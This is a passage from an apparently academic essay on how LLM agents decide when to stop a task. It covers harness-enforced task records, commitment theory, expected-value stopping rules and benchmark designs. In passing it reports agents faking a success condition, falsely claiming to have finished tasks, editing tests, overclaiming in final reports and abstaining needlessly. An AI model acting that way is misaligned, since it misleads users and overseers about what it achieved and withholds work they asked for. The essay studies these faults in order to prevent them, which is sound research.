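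In the first faulty run, an administrator removes the booking tool during the search. Before the next action, the harness finds that the tool is missing from its list, so condition (a) holds, perhaps before the agent has tried to book anything. The harness blocks further searching, has the model send the user the free rooms found so far, and suspends the task. The task can resume if the tool comes back, or close as achieved if the user replies that she has booked a room herself.

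In the second run, the user writes that she has cancelled the workshop. The model classifies the message as a withdrawal, and the harness confirms that the sender is allowed to release the agent. The harness then blocks any further calls to the booking tool for this task. The agent reports that it has booked nothing, and the run ends. If the same message had come from a colleague, the sender check would have failed and the agent would have had to ask the user. If the user had only written that some people might not make it on Tuesday, the "in doubt" line would have applied.

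The third agent lists one building and replies that no room is available. Here the record prevents a stop, because it shows that no booking is confirmed, the tool still exists, the agent has not listed the other four buildings, and nobody has withdrawn the request. The harness therefore returns the reply to the model with the names of those four buildings, and the run continues. The model needs a separate action for asking the user a question, because otherwise the harness would reject a sensible question as a premature stop.

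Adding the record to the model's history would be easier than having the harness enforce it, but probably much less effective. Chen, Singh and colleagues tested summaries that kept a trace of every executed call or a ledger of the actions already tried. Their agent still looped in 52.0–62.7% of runs, close to the 57.3% with ordinary summaries.

### Recent proposals

Several researchers have proposed bringing commitment and reconsideration back into agents built on language models, mostly without testing whether this makes agents stop at better times. Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compare ten older architectures with eight current frameworks and 42 specialised systems. They use a five-level scale to rate how much of an old mechanism a new system contains. A stored record of an intention reaches only the middle level, because the next level requires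 a trigger that automatically alters what the agent does when circumstances change. They list persistent intentions with rules for reconsidering them as one of five combinations of mechanisms that current systems lack, but do not claim that adding them would improve performance.

Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, built and tested an agent in which a language model turns the user's question into an intention with a "satisfaction condition" that a program can check without consulting the model. In their worked example, the agent must calculate how long a marathon runner would take to cover the distance to the Moon, and the condition is that the agent's store of facts contains a final answer. The agent writes a plan, carries out the steps, checks each one and replans if a check fails. The loop ends when the condition holds or after a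 fixed number of cycles.

Using Qwen3-8B, the agent correctly answered 9.4% of 53 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants, in a single pass. When it could try each question over several rounds and revise its plans after wrong answers, it got 13.2% right in at least one round, a difference of two questions. Both scores come from versions of the same agent, so they don't show whether the explicit condition helped. The loop also has no condition for dropping a goal that is impossible or whose reason has lapsed, so it implements only one of the classical grounds. Without its limit on cycles, the agent would be close to blindly committed.

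Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, focuses on the reason for an action. In his example, an assistant learns of a user's interview and plans to wish her luck the next morning. If she then writes that the interview is off, an ordinary timer would send the message anyway. In Yang's design, a language model must review each planned message when it falls due, along with anything the user has written since, and then approve, change, postpone or cancel it. If the user writes while the model is deciding, the program discards the decision and starts again with the new message included. The same rule would help an agent that is about to book a room while a cancellation waits in the queue.

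The assistant reconsiders only when something happens, when it is about to act and at set intervals, because reconsidering everything all the time would defeat the purpose of having a plan. Yang has published a working prototype and illustrates it with one conversation, but doesn't measure how often the model makes the right decision.

*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) gives similar design advice. Once an agent adopts a plan, the program around it carries out the plan in checked steps until something triggers reconsideration, such as new evidence, a failed precondition or too much risk. In Nowaczyk's example, an agent looks after the batteries of a vehicle fleet. If a check fails, a supervising component prevents any action on the vehicle, gives a short explanation and hands the case to a person. Nowaczyk doesn't test the design, but it covers what the agent should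 do after it stops, which loop guards leave out.

### Completion checks and instructions to keep going

Commercial harnesses already contain parts of such a record. In Rao and Georgeff's terms, the goal command in Anthropic's Claude Code is roughly single-minded, because its checking model can end the run when the goal is met or impossible. The documented grounds for stopping don't include the reason for the goal no longer holding. If the user's condition is "a room is booked for Tuesday" and the calendar shows that the workshop is cancelled, the checking model is not instructed to consider that. OpenAI's similar command for Codex also stops when the user interrupts it, but this helps only if she is paying attention.

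A developer whose agent quits too early can add a line to the prompt such as "Keep going until the room is booked", which takes less work than building a check. Read literally, this line describes blind commitment, because success is the only reason it gives for stopping. The LiteRAG loop has the same policy in code. But unlike a blindly committed agent in Rao and Georgeff's logic, a language model can recognise that its task is hopeless, and the instruction then leaves it no honest way to end the run. It can disobey, use up the budget, claim a success it hasn't had, or make the success condition true in some unintended way, as Matter's agents did when they faked a missing package.

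A better instruction would include the other grounds for stopping: "Keep going until the room is booked. If that becomes impossible or I call it off, stop and tell me why." But the agent may not follow it. In the experiment with failing search tools, enforcing a stopping rule worked much more reliably than stating it. Asking the agent to confirm that it should stop is also unreliable, as GPT-5.6 Sol's unfinished documentation task in SkillHorizon shows. A harness with a task record would have prevented that run from ending early.

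### Objections

Many goals can't be checked by a program, such as whether a report is persuasive or a room is pleasant enough for a workshop. This weakens the achievement condition but leaves much of the rest of the record intact, because a harness can still check whether a tool exists or who sent a message. It can also check requirements that any good result must meet, such as the number of seats. Such tests can prove that the work is unfinished but not that it is good. It makes sense to use them to reject false claims that the work is finished and to leave acceptance to the user, as Shi and colleagues do.

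A bad test can also do harm, because an agent can satisfy it without achieving the goal. Lawton and colleagues' condition holds as soon as the agent stores a final answer, even if the answer is wrong. If a harness keeps the run going until the test passes, the agent has more chances to pass it without solving the task. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra repeatedly claimed to have finished tasks it never solved. All of these claims failed the tests, but one might have passed a weaker test.

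Developers can reduce this risk by testing the result in the environment, where possible, and keeping the test out of the agent's reach. An agent that can edit the tests will sometimes do so. The other conditions in the record also help, because an agent that may report failure has less need to fake success, as Matter's results suggest. These measures don't fix a bad test, and failure conditions need the same care as tests of success. If the failure condition were "impossible if the booking tool returns an error", a single time-out would end the search.

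The most serious difficulty is that a model often has to judge whether a condition holds, and it may judge badly. Wei and colleagues' agents often recorded invalid cancellations as valid in their own ledgers. Such judgements can vary even when the evidence stays the same. In three runs of IAL-Scan's filter on the same 340 candidates, GPT-5.5 kept 68, 64 and 60 of the 68 confirmed loops. The first run kept all 68 because the researchers had confirmed only loops from that run's reports. GPT-5.4-mini kept 41 of the 68.

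In that filter, the model can only dismiss candidates, and it must give specific grounds, such as a firm limit on the loop. IAL-Scan accepts those grounds only if the relevant code supports them. A harness could treat claims of impossibility the same way, accepting one only if the model can point to the error about the missing tool or to results from all five buildings. The model's judgement would then matter only where the evidence is open to interpretation.

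Developers can also give the judgement to a second model that receives the record and the tool results but not the agent's account of its progress. This should help if the agent's own reasoning has led it to conclude wrongly that it has finished, and less if both models misread the same message. Imperfect judgements can still be useful. In the search experiment, the enforced rule improved success even though it relied on the agents' own verdicts.

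## Stopping when success is possible but unlikely

The task record for the workshop treats a room as impossible once the agent has listed all five buildings and found nothing that fits. But suppose the agent can also ask the forty people who have booked rooms for Tuesday to give theirs up. One of them might agree, so getting a room is still possible. Most users would rather hear that every building is full than have their agent pester forty colleagues, yet none of the classical grounds lets the agent stop, because it doesn't have a room, it doesn't believe that getting one is impossible, and the user still wants one.

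The gap comes from the impossibility condition. Cohen and Levesque's version and Rao and Georgeff's both depend only on whether success is possible, not on how likely it is or what resources it would take.

A designer could tell the agent to treat any chance below 5% as impossible. This rule ignores what is at stake, and it fails when small chances add up. Suppose each of the five buildings has a 4% chance of a late cancellation, independently of the others. The agent would treat a cancellation in any given building as impossible. Since the classical agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs, it would conclude that no building will have a room, although the chance that at least one will is about 18%.

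### A search tool that may be broken

An invented example shows how an agent could weigh the chance of success against the cost. The agent needs one useful search result. Before it starts, the probability that its search tool works is 0.8. A working tool returns something useful half the time, and a broken one never does. After n useless results in a row, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) gives the probability that the tool works:

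```
P(works | n useless)  =  0.8 · 0.5ⁿ / (0.8 · 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)
```

The next call succeeds with half that probability. Suppose a useful result is worth 1, each call subtracts 0.05, and stopping without a result is worth 0.

| Useless results so far | Probability that the tool works | Chance that the next call is useful | Expected gain from one more call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 | +0.35 |
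| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | +0.28 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.17 | +0.12 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | +0.05 |
| 5 | 0.11 | 0.056 | +0.006 |
| 6 | 0.06 | 0.029 | −0.021 |

The agent should stop after the sixth useless result, even though there is still a 6% chance that the tool works. No number of useless results would bring this chance to zero, because a working tool could produce any run of them by bad luck. To establish that the search cannot succeed, the agent would need evidence no working tool could produce, such as a "tool no longer exists" error.

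On average, an agent that stops after six useless results gains 0.65 per question. An agent that keeps going until it has used forty calls gains 0.32, and one that gives up after the first useless result gains 0.35. The exact stopping point matters much less, since stopping after four useless results gives about 0.64 and stopping after ten gives 0.62. An agent with only a rough idea of the probabilities can therefore do nearly as well as one that knows them exactly.

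Making the result ten times as valuable only delays the stopping point from the sixth useless result to the ninth, because by then each further failure roughly halves the chance of success. A good fallback makes the agent stop earlier. Suppose the agent can answer from memory and be right 40% of the time, about as often as Claude Haiku 4.5 was when the harness cut off its failing searches. A useful result then adds only 0.6 to what the agent already has, so it should stop after the fifth useless result, which was also the threshold the harness enforced in that experiment.

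### Looking further ahead

The table considers only one more call, although the agent could plan several. Planning further ahead wouldn't change the decision in this example. Each useless result lowers the chance that the next call will succeed, so if the seventh call isn't worth its price, no later call will be either, and a series of such calls would lose money on average.

This argument fails if the prospects can improve. Suppose a question needs two facts, and neither is worth anything alone. The first call then looks like a pure loss, so an agent that considered only one call at a time would never start. But if the tool certainly works, and every useful result supplies a missing fact, the agent needs four calls on average to get both. It would give up an average of 0.20 for an answer worth 1. The argument also fails when a server is restarting, because a call may be pointless now but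 very likely to succeed in an hour. The agent should suspend that goal, not drop it.

The general rule covers all of these cases:

```
stop when   V(continue)  <  V(stop)
```

V(continue) is the average value of the outcome, minus further costs, if the agent goes on for now and stops later if that becomes the better choice. V(stop) is the value of stopping now, including any fallback and anything else the agent could do with the remaining budget. Leask's thesis on how agents revise their intentions, *GROVE*, gives the example of a Mars rover that is collecting rocks and discovers another one on the way. If the rover can't carry them all, it may have to abandon a rock it could still collect, even after making progress towards that rock. None of the three classical grounds covers this case either.

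Continuing has a higher expected value when the agent can stop later. Suppose an agent has had one useless result and has 39 calls left. If it assumes it must keep making calls until it succeeds or runs out, its expected loss from continuing is 0.05, so it stops. If it can stop after the sixth useless result, its expected gain from continuing is 0.50.

### Learning when to stop

A real agent, unlike the one in the example, has to estimate the odds. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained a predictor to do this while a language model writes out the solution to a problem. A correct final answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and giving up has a fixed value in between, which represents passing the question to a human expert or a stronger model. Before each new token, the predictor estimates the probability that the final answer will be correct, and the model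 gives up if that probability is lower than the value of giving up.

To train the predictor, the researchers let the model finish many solutions and labelled every point in each solution by whether that solution's final answer was correct. They then trained a small network to predict the label from the model's internal activity at that point. The network adds almost no computation to running the model.

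On competition mathematics problems, Phi-3-mini was right 16% of the time when it answered everything. When the method made it give up on 90% of its attempts, it was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the best method that decided at a fixed point whether to give up. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative. But a system that answers only one question in ten has limited use. On easier school mathematics problems, giving up on 10% of attempts raised accuracy from 87–88% to 92%. The method also screened a model's replies for toxic text, and once it had withheld 30% of the replies, none of the rest were toxic.

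These results are weaker evidence for the full stopping rule than for the predictor. In the accuracy tests, Davidov and colleagues set the threshold so that the model gave up on a chosen share of attempts. This requires the predictor to rank attempts correctly, but not to give accurate probabilities. An agent that compares its chance of success with the real value of a fallback does need accurate probabilities, and the researchers acknowledge that their predictor's could be better.

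Their rule also compares giving up now with going on to the end, so it leaves out the option to continue for a while and then decide. They prove that the rule does at least as well as never giving up. They guarantee that it does as well as a single later check only if attempts that look hopeless can't recover before that check. The same assumption makes it enough to look one call ahead in the search example.

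In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make the decision in words. (They are not the Liu and colleagues who built SkillHorizon.) In their main test, a simulated doctor asks a simulated patient questions. After each answer, the trained model decides whether the doctor knows enough for a diagnosis. If so, a separate model makes the diagnosis.

The training examples came in pairs. The researchers looked for conversations in which one question and its answer raised the chance of a correct diagnosis by at least 50 percentage points, and labelled that point "stop". They then replaced the last question with a less helpful one, so that the chance stayed below 30%, and labelled the result "continue". Both conversations in a pair were equally long, so the model couldn't use length to tell them apart. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the model learned to give such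 an explanation before its decision.

A small Qwen model trained with CaRT led to more correct diagnoses than a rule that always stopped after the model's average number of questions. The untrained model and one trained on ordinary examples did about as well as such a rule. On a separate set of skin conditions, both did worse than the rule, while the CaRT model still did better. The model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had said. Some of the search agents had the same fault when they answered at the deadline rather than in response to useless results. CaRT also improved accuracy on competition mathematics while using fewer tokens.

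But Liu and colleagues study stopping because the agent has enough information, not because it is unlikely ever to get enough. They removed test conversations in which the chance of a correct diagnosis never reached 10%, which are the ones where an agent ought to give up. Neither study covers long tasks with tools. In the mathematics and toxicity tests, a model works on its own text, and in the medical test, a model asks at most twenty questions of a patient who always answers.

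### Halfway through a research task

Agents that use tools over long tasks seem to be much harder to predict. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether standard uncertainty measures reveal that a run will fail. (This is not the team behind Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench.) Five open models answered difficult research questions by searching the web and reading pages, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At each step, the model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers also calculated several measures from the model's token probabilities.

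They scored each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the measure rates a randomly chosen failed run as more likely to fail than a randomly chosen successful run, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect predictor would score 1. The score depends only on how the measure ranks the runs, so it doesn't change if a model overstates its confidence by the same amount on every run.

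Halfway through a run, none of the measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining the measures didn't help, and the best way of combining a model's confidence over several steps raised the halfway score only to 0.62. Even these scores rely on information a harness wouldn't have, because nobody can tell that a run is halfway through until it has finished.

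Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, 87% of runs contained an explicit change of approach, with an average of 8.5 per run. An agent may be rightly pessimistic about its current line of search and then find the answer with another. Stated confidence became more closely related to success after the last change, which supports their explanation. However, confidence would also become more informative if the agent had just collected more evidence by then.

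Such a weak signal is of little use for a stopping rule. Suppose the harness flagged every run in which confidence was below 80% at the halfway point. On average, it would flag 62% of the runs that later failed, but flagged runs would fail only slightly more often than runs overall (68% compared with 62%). If these averages described a single group of 100 runs, stopping every flagged run would stop about 38 of the 62 runs that would have failed and 18 of the 38 that would have succeeded.

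The chance of success would be about 32% for a flagged run and 46% for the others. The flag should change the decision only if stopping, including the work it saves, is worth between 0.32 and 0.46 times as much as a success. Below that range the agent should continue every run, and above it the agent should stop every run. A fixed budget would do almost as well in most cases.

The agent's stated confidence can't simply replace the probability in the formula either. At the halfway point, the models were on average 77% confident they would succeed, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. An agent that trusted its own estimate would continue far too often.

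Outcomes may be easier to predict on coding tasks. On a set of command-line tasks, predictions made halfway through a run had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78 for three of the models. The researchers suggest this is because an agent that has changed files can't switch approach as easily as one that has only read web pages, and the agents did switch less often on these tasks. Other signals, such as the models' internal activity, might also work better. Davidov and colleagues used that activity, but this study didn't, so their kind of predictor remains untested on long research tasks.

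The researchers also compared two ways of using confidence. One made the agent pause and reflect whenever its confidence fell below a threshold during a run. The other let the agent finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was low. Restarting gave more correct answers for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three question sets. But neither method lets the agent give up on a question, and restarting doesn't shorten the first failed run.

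These results don't contradict the search example, because the two concern different decisions. After six useless results, an agent can have good evidence that a tool is probably broken and still be unable to predict whether it will answer the question, since it may find another source. Value-based stopping should therefore work better for deciding when to abandon a means, such as the tool, than an end, such as answering the question.

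### The cost of reconsidering

An agent could calculate the expected utility of continuing (the average benefit, weighted by probability) after every step and stop when it is no longer positive. Singh saw Cohen and Levesque's two basic grounds for dropping a goal, that it has been achieved or is impossible, as special cases of this rule, because pursuing such a goal has no positive expected utility. But he objected that the general rule would bring back the constant reconsideration that intentions are meant to prevent.

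Singh's alternative was to fix the size of the commitment at the start and subtract the cost of each action from it. In the search example, the agent would start with a commitment of 0.8, the chance of success times the value of the result. Each call reduces the commitment by 0.05, so the agent wouldn't have to reconsider until it had made sixteen calls. If it then gave up, it would gain 0.56 per question on average, compared with 0.65 for an agent that stops after six calls.

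Better timing can add at most the difference of 0.09 here, and each assessment of whether to continue reduces that gain. An agent that assesses its prospects after every useless result does so about twice per question on average. If each assessment subtracted more than about 0.045, nearly as much as a search does, Singh's agent would do better. This is a realistic concern for agents built on language models, because asking the model whether to continue requires another model call. An agent that works out the limit of six before it starts gets the full 0.65 without any further assessments, as long as nothing unexpected happens.

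How often an agent should reconsider therefore depends on how often something unexpected happens. Kinny and Georgeff tested this in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of the Tileworld, a simulated world that Pollack and Ringuette had built for experiments on reasoning strategies and described in *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990). A robot moves around a grid and scores points by reaching holes, which appear and disappear as it moves. It has to choose a hole and plan a path to it, and the world keeps changing while it plans.

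Kinny and Georgeff compared bold agents, which carry out their whole plan before reconsidering it, with cautious agents, which reconsider at every opportunity. They also varied how fast the world changed and how much time planning took. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents did better because they noticed sooner that a goal had disappeared or a better one had appeared.

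As Leask recounts, agents that immediately gave up impossible intentions did better in most cases than blindly committed ones. Agents did best when they reconsidered in response to certain changes in the world. Such an agent avoids most of the effort of constant reconsideration but still reacts when its target disappears.

Later researchers tried to let the agent choose when to reconsider. In a model by Russell and Wefald that Leask describes, an agent should deliberate only when the expected improvement in its actions is worth more than the time deliberation takes. But working out whether deliberation is worthwhile can take as much effort as deliberating. Schut and Wooldridge applied the idea to agents in changing worlds, and their agents became less committed as the world changed faster, without anyone setting the level of commitment by hand. In later work, they and their colleagues calculated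 the policy in advance, so the agent only had to look up what to do. The resulting agents achieved more, though the total cost of their actions was also higher.

This supports having a language-model agent reconsider in response to events, as Yang's assistant largely does. If the workshop agent is searching a fixed list of rooms, it has little reason to reconsider after each building. However, the simulated robot could see at once whether its hole was still there, whereas an agent's harness can react only to the changes it was built to detect.

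### Whether cost can count as a reason

Cohen and Levesque's relativized goal lets a designer account for effort without adding a new condition to the classical ones. The designer could make the reason q "getting the room is still worth the effort", and the agent could drop the goal once it believed otherwise. After six useless results, an agent doesn't have enough evidence to believe that its search tool will never work, but it can believe that success is too unlikely to justify another call.

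This also helps the agent report honestly. It can say that it stopped because the only option left was to ask forty people to give up their rooms, instead of falsely claiming that there is no way to get a room. The user may then reply that the workshop matters enough to ask them.

The main drawback is that the agent's commitment becomes less stable. A cancellation arrives as a message, but the value of continuing changes a little with every step, so an agent with this reason would always have grounds to reconsider. Singh's objection to following expected utility then applies to q as well. The designer also has to add a rule that makes the agent stop, as with any other reason.

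A second problem is that the user decides what the room is worth to her, and the agent can only guess. An agent that guesses too low could stop after one building and say the search was no longer worth the effort. If the reason for continuing were only "the user still wants this", a tester could point out that she hadn't withdrawn her request. If the reason also took effort into account, the tester would have to dispute the agent's estimate, and the results on early confidence suggest that such estimates are often poor.

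The user can avoid much of this by agreeing in advance what she is willing to spend. The reason then becomes something like "the search is within the limits that the user set", which a harness can check. Cost fits into q formally, but it seems better to list it separately in the task record, because the agent should respond differently. After a cancellation it should book nothing, whereas after reaching a limit it should let the user decide whether to go on. For the workshop, the extra lines might be:

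```
Not worth it if    the agent has used 25 turns, or the only option left is
                   to ask people to give up their rooms.
When not worth it  Tell the user what is left to try and what it would
                   cost. Suspend until she answers.
```

With these lines, an agent that stops after one building can't cite the expense as its reason, because it has reached neither limit. The limits will sometimes be wrong, and an agent may stop at the twenty-fifth turn when it would have found a room on the next. But because the agent suspends the task and says what is left, the user can correct the mistake with one message.

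## Testing whether an agent stops for the right reason

Most agent benchmarks contain only solvable tasks and score an agent by how many it completes. An agent taking such a test never has a good reason to give up, so it loses no points if it can't recognise a hopeless task.

Suppose two agents attempt 100 tasks, of which 60 are achievable, 25 are infeasible, and 15 are withdrawn by the user partway through. An achievable task ends correctly if the agent completes it, and an infeasible or withdrawn task ends correctly if the agent stops and says why.

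| Tasks that end correctly | Achievable (60) | Infeasible (25) | Withdrawn (15) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 54 | 5 | 3 | 62 |
| Agent B | 30 | 20 | 12 | 62 |

Both agents score 62. Agent A rarely stops when it should, while agent B usually does but completes only half of the achievable tasks. On the achievable tasks alone, A would score 90% and B 50%. A developer who relied on that test would choose A without learning that it books rooms for cancelled workshops. As with FeasiGen, the combined score depends on the mix of tasks. With 90 achievable tasks and ten where the agent should stop, A would score 83 and B 53.

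Real agents can also have nearly equal overall scores but make different errors. *AgentAbstain* gives each agent two versions of a task, one that it should carry out and one that it should decline or ask about. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 59.4%. But Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out, while Opus was right on 76.5%. On the tasks they should have declined or asked about, Gemini was right on 65.4% and Opus on 79.0%.

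Along with the false continue rate on infeasible tasks, a tester needs the false stop rate, the share of achievable, still wanted tasks that the agent abandons. The success rate on achievable tasks can't replace it, because B's 50% success, for example, doesn't show how often B gave up.

If B abandoned 27 of the 30 achievable tasks it failed, its false stop rate is 27/60, or 45%. If it instead worked on all 30 to the end and got them wrong, its success rate would be the same but its false stop rate would be zero. It would then need more skill rather than a better stopping rule. The tester therefore has to check how each failed run ended. A run counts as a false stop if the agent wrongly reports "done" with half its budget left, but not if it runs out of budget.

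### Three questions about each run

The two rates measure how often an agent stops at the wrong time, but not why. An evaluator can use the classical conditions to ask three questions about each run. Was there a reason to stop, meaning the goal was achieved, impossible or no longer wanted? Did the agent believe there was? Did it stop or continue in line with that belief?

The agent can only respond to a ground once it has evidence of it. Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Self-Awareness*, judge the agent from the first point at which decisive evidence is available, which may come only after a tool call. (This is another team again from the Chens cited earlier.) The answers combine in eight ways:

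| Ground present? | Agent believes it is? | What the agent does | Fault | Remedy to try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Stops | None | None |
| Yes | Yes | Continues | Integration | Have the harness enforce the stop |
| Yes | No | Continues | Perception | Clearer tool messages, a prompt to check |
| Yes | No | Stops | Perception and commitment | Give no credit, and test it without the ground |
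| No | Yes | Stops | Perception | Require evidence for the claim |
| No | Yes | Continues | Perception and integration | Correct the belief before enforcing any stop |
| No | No | Stops | Commitment | Have the harness refuse to end the run |
| No | No | Continues | None | None |

An agent has a fault of perception when it has a false belief about whether there is a ground for stopping, or fails to notice one. It has a fault of integration when it believes something that requires it to stop, but the belief doesn't affect what it does. It has a fault of commitment when it stops without any belief that would justify stopping, which breaks Cohen and Levesque's persistence clause.

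In two of the faulty combinations, the agent does the right thing by luck. Suppose the workshop agent gives up after one building and hasn't noticed that the booking tool has just disappeared. Stopping was correct, but the agent would also have stopped if the tool had still worked. Or suppose it wrongly concludes that the tool has gone, keeps searching anyway and books a room. A harness that enforced this agent's own judgements would make it worse, because it would stop the agent before it booked the room.

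The tester also has to record why the agent believed it should stop. If the tool is missing and the agent replies, "I have booked a room," it deserves no credit for stopping, even though the task was impossible. Chen and colleagues give full credit only if the agent identifies the obstacle, doesn't invent a result, abandons the task itself and gives the correct reason. In one of their tasks, the agent must recover eleven records, but only five ever existed.

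On 64 such tasks, an agent built on GPT-5.5 identified the obstacle in 54 but earned full credit in 26. The other 28 tasks in which it identified the obstacle aren't all failures of integration, because the agent could also lose credit for the reason it gave. With so few tasks, the true rate of full credit could plausibly be from about 30% to 53%.

They also found that a harness can make an agent look better than it is. When the harness filed the notice that the task was impossible, 53 of the 64 runs contained a valid notice, but the agent wrote none of them. A user may not care whether the agent or the harness stopped the run, but a tester who credits the agent will expect it to behave the same way in a harness that doesn't file the notice.

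### Matched versions of a task

The most direct way to control whether a ground for stopping is present is to run the same task in versions that differ in one condition. *AgentAbstain* contains 263 pairs of such versions, each with a single change to the request, the environment or the tools. A pair counts only if the agent gets both versions right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts with probability p gets both right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%.

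A pair can still miss an agent that reacts to anything resembling a ground. Each ground therefore needs a look-alike as well. For the workshop, the versions might be:

| Ground | Version in which it holds | Look-alike in which it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Achieved | The user already has a room with 20 seats | The user already has a room, but with 12 seats |
| Impossible | The booking tool no longer exists | The booking tool times out once |
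| Reason gone | The user cancels the workshop | The user writes that some people may not make it |

Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, show why look-alikes matter. They gave agents 200 reports of bugs that had already been fixed, so the right response was to leave the code alone. Five models made unnecessary changes in 35–65% of cases. Some agents never tried to reproduce the bug, which is a fault of perception. Others found that it was gone but edited the code anyway, which is a fault of integration.

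For 150 bugs, the researchers instead applied a weaker agent's faulty fix, so the code still needed work. The table shows how often two models left the code unchanged, first with only the bug report and then with an instruction to reproduce the bug and either fix it or abstain.

| Runs with no change to the code (%) | Claude Sonnet 4.6, report only | Claude Sonnet 4.6, may abstain | GPT-5.4 mini, report only | GPT-5.4 mini, may abstain |
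|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug already fixed (no change needed) | 65.0 | 80.5 | 60.5 | 88.5 |
| Faulty fix (change needed) | 70.7 | 81.3 | 77.3 | 93.6 |

Both models left the code alone at least as often when it contained a faulty fix as when it was already fixed, so many of their correct stops probably didn't come from a reliable check. The comparison is rough, because the bugs with a faulty fix were harder, and the models solved only about a quarter of them even when starting from the original code. Telling the models they could abstain didn't lower success on ordinary unfixed bugs, so a test that used only fixed and unfixed bugs would have shown no downside to the instruction.

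Tuning an agent on one kind of task can do similar damage. Chen and colleagues had a program search for changes to the harness that produced more correct stops on blocked customer-service tasks. On new tasks, the resulting agent stopped correctly in 8 of 32 cases, no more than before, and the number of feasible tasks it completed fell from 19 of 32 to 9. With a harness from a separate search that also rewarded completing feasible tasks, the agent completed 19 and stopped correctly in 10. The researchers ran each task only once, so the two extra correct stops are weak evidence of improvement, but the loss of ten completed tasks is large enough to take seriously.

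Matched versions have weaknesses too. A change meant to make a task infeasible may leave another way to do it, as happened in about 5% of FeasiGen's tasks. An agent can also fail a pair because it can't do the achievable version. *AgentAbstain* therefore also reports results for only the pairs in which the agent handled the achievable version correctly. The median agent still failed to abstain in 41% of those.

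A difference between versions also doesn't show what the agent believed. In 74% of the *AgentAbstain* failures where the reason to stop emerged during the run, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result. It had the information in those runs, but may have misread the result or understood it and carried on.

### Asking the agent what it believes

To tell whether an agent misread its situation or understood it but failed to act, a tester can copy the conversation at the relevant point, ask the agent a question in the copy, and then discard the copy. Zhang and colleagues did this with the failing search tool. The question should be about the reason for stopping ("Can you still complete this task?"), not just the last result.

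Asking the question during the real run may change what the agent does. When Gloaguen and colleagues told agents to check and perhaps abstain, both correct and incorrect stops became more common. When they told agents only to reproduce the bug first, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of correct stops barely changed, at 65.5%, and GPT-5.4 mini's fell to 47.5%. An option may also change an agent's behavior even if the agent never uses it. In one case from *Drift-Bench* (2026), an agent that could ask for clarification gave up after an empty result without asking, while the same agent without that option moved on and finished the task.

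Asking the question in a copy of the run keeps it from affecting the original, but the question may still prompt a judgement that the agent would not otherwise have made. An agent that answers "no, the booking tool is gone" only when asked had the information but may never have used it to form a belief. A tester can look for the same judgement in the agent's reasoning before the question, although an agent may have a belief without mentioning it.

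An agent's stated belief also may not drive its action. Okcu and colleagues tracked an agent's reported beliefs and preferred moves as it reasoned in a maze, and found that changes in the beliefs did not consistently explain changes in the preferred move. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) responds to a related objection, that a belief researchers extract from a model may be only part of what governs its action. Its main evidence compares the payoff the agent could have had by acting on the belief with the payoff it got. This comparison shows that the agent failed to use information it had, whether or not the belief helped produce the action.

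In the scheme above, a fault of integration should likewise mean that the agent gave the right answer when asked and then didn't act on it. That behavior is enough to justify trying an enforced rule, but it doesn't prove that the agent had a belief that didn't affect what it did.

### Forcing a choice and changing the budget

A tester can also copy a run, then make one copy stop and the other continue. Comparing the results shows which choice would have been better, and therefore whether the agent's expectations were sound. Zhang and colleagues found that when a tool was failing, Qwen2.5-7B overestimated its chances of succeeding by answering immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B underestimated them.

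Forced continuation is especially useful when nobody knows whether a stop was premature. If an agent gives up and one of twenty forced continuations succeeds, the task was achievable. If all twenty fail, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the agent could still have a chance of success of up to about 14%:

```
(1 − p)^20  =  0.05     gives     p  ≈  0.14
```

Here p is the highest chance of success that would still produce twenty failures in a row at least 5% of the time. Bringing this limit below 5% takes about sixty failures in a row. Even then, the result applies only to this agent, and a stronger one might succeed. Forced runs also need an environment that the tester can copy and reset, because a task such as booking a real room shouldn't be attempted sixty times.

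Changing the budget tests whether an agent stops because of the evidence or the deadline. Doubling the budget showed that the smaller search agents were answering at the deadline. Qwen3-32B was a less obvious case because it seemed to stop more readily as failures accumulated, but Δ, the comparison at equal step counts, was zero. With twice the budget, it answered one step later and made 46% more tool calls but didn't succeed more often.

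An agent that stops later when given a larger turn budget isn't always making a mistake. With twice as many turns, it may have good reason to try a slower method that it couldn't have finished before. The test is most informative when extra turns can't help, such as after the user has cancelled the task. Because the test compares groups of runs, it can't show why an agent stopped in any one of them.

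### What agents report about their own work

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) show in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* that an agent's final message can be an unreliable guide to what it believes. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as checking a billing service for security problems, and asked for an account of what each review had covered. The jobs were feasible, and the files fitted within every model's input limit.

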